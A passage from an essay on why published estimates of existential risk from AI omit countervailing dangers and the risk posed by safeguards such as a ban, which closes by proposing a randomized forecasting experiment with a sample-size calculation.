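None of the 70 stories describes an existential catastrophe caused by a safeguard. Seven speakers feared that building AI would lead to authoritarian rule. The optimists who objected to restrictions said that restrictions would impede research and progress and crowd out more concrete concerns. These harms are much less severe than permanent tyranny. The podcast's guests could raise any topic and did not have to give numbers, so neither a survey question nor the difficulty of estimation explains the omission well.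 It may mean that few people think about safeguard risk at all. However, only one argument in the catalogue called for a halt, so the guests had little reason to discuss what a halt might lead to. The models were also used to find statements about the risks and effects of AI, and could have missed a warning about governments.

### One decision behind many numbers

The explanations can all be partly true because they apply at different stages. People's interests or training may determine which questions they study. The question then determines the form of the calculation, and the remaining dangers are hard to estimate, which discourages anyone from adding them later. Motive could therefore affect only a funder's or author's choice of subject, without biasing the answers that follow.

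Carlsmith's choice of scope carried over into later estimates. Carlsmith chose the six premises, Open Philanthropy's reviewers judged them, and Good Judgment put them to its superforecasters. Good Judgment also added questions, listed in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, but these too were only about AI. The resulting probabilities varied widely, but all were estimated within the scope Carlsmith had set, so the dozens of numbers amount to only about one independent case of the omission.

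Of the four explanations, the available evidence best supports the view that estimates omit the benefits of AI because the question didn't ask about them. People estimate other dangers when the question includes them, as the 2022 forecasters and McAleese did. The form of the argument matters less, since the superforecasters who estimated AI risk directly, without a chain of steps, also left other dangers out. The evidence is less clear for safeguard risk, because authors who ask broader questions still give no figure for it. They could omit it because it is difficult to estimate or because it has received little attention, and no published evidence so far distinguishes between the two.

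These judgments rest on a small number of works. The comparison with asteroids depends heavily on one researcher, and the evidence from debate comes from one podcast. About half a dozen authors changed their question, and several of them drew on Bostrom or Ord.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Survey organisers could learn more by assigning forecasters at random to different questions. Everyone would first say how worried they are about AI. One group would then estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, assuming that somebody builds advanced AI. A second group would estimate total risk this century and afterwards list the dangers they had counted. Two more groups would estimate total risk twice, first with advanced AI and then without it. For the second estimate, one group would assume that the technology had proved impossible, and the other that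 a worldwide ban had prevented it.

Random assignment lets the organisers subtract one group's estimate from another's, provided they use averages rather than medians. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average estimate of catastrophe from AI is 12%, and that the average total risk is 15% with AI, 6% if AI is impossible and 9% if governments ban it. Dangers other than AI then account for 3 points of the risk with AI (15 − 12) and all 6 points if AI is impossible, so forgone protection is 3 points. The ban adds another 3 points (9 − 6), which is the safeguard risk.

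Half of each group would work through Carlsmith's six premises before answering, to test the effect of the argument's form. Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Form of the argument | People who work through the premises first report smaller dangers from other causes |
| Question asked | Countervailing risks appear in the paired answers, by similar amounts among worried people and sceptics |
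| Difficulty | Many people skip the paired questions, or give very different answers a month later |
| Interests and habits | Sceptics report large countervailing risks and worried people report small ones |

If worried people and sceptics disagreed about how many other disasters AI would prevent, that would not prove that motives had shaped their answers. Some people may be worried about AI because they think it would prevent few. To check, the organisers could tell a random half of the forecasters, truthfully, that legislators considering a pause will see the results. Honest disagreement should be the same in both halves, but motivated disagreement should be wider among the forecasters who know their answers might influence a law.

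The experiment would need many people because estimates of AI risk vary so much. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation σ of 20 percentage points, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ of 3 points at the usual 5% level of significance. The number of people required in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 700

A sample of 2,800 people, in four groups of 700, would also be large enough to detect a 6-point difference between the countervailing risks that sceptics and worried people report, if the two camps were equally large. Almost exactly that many people took part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The 2023 adversarial collaboration had 22 participants and the 2022 tournament had 169, which is far too few to detect such a difference.
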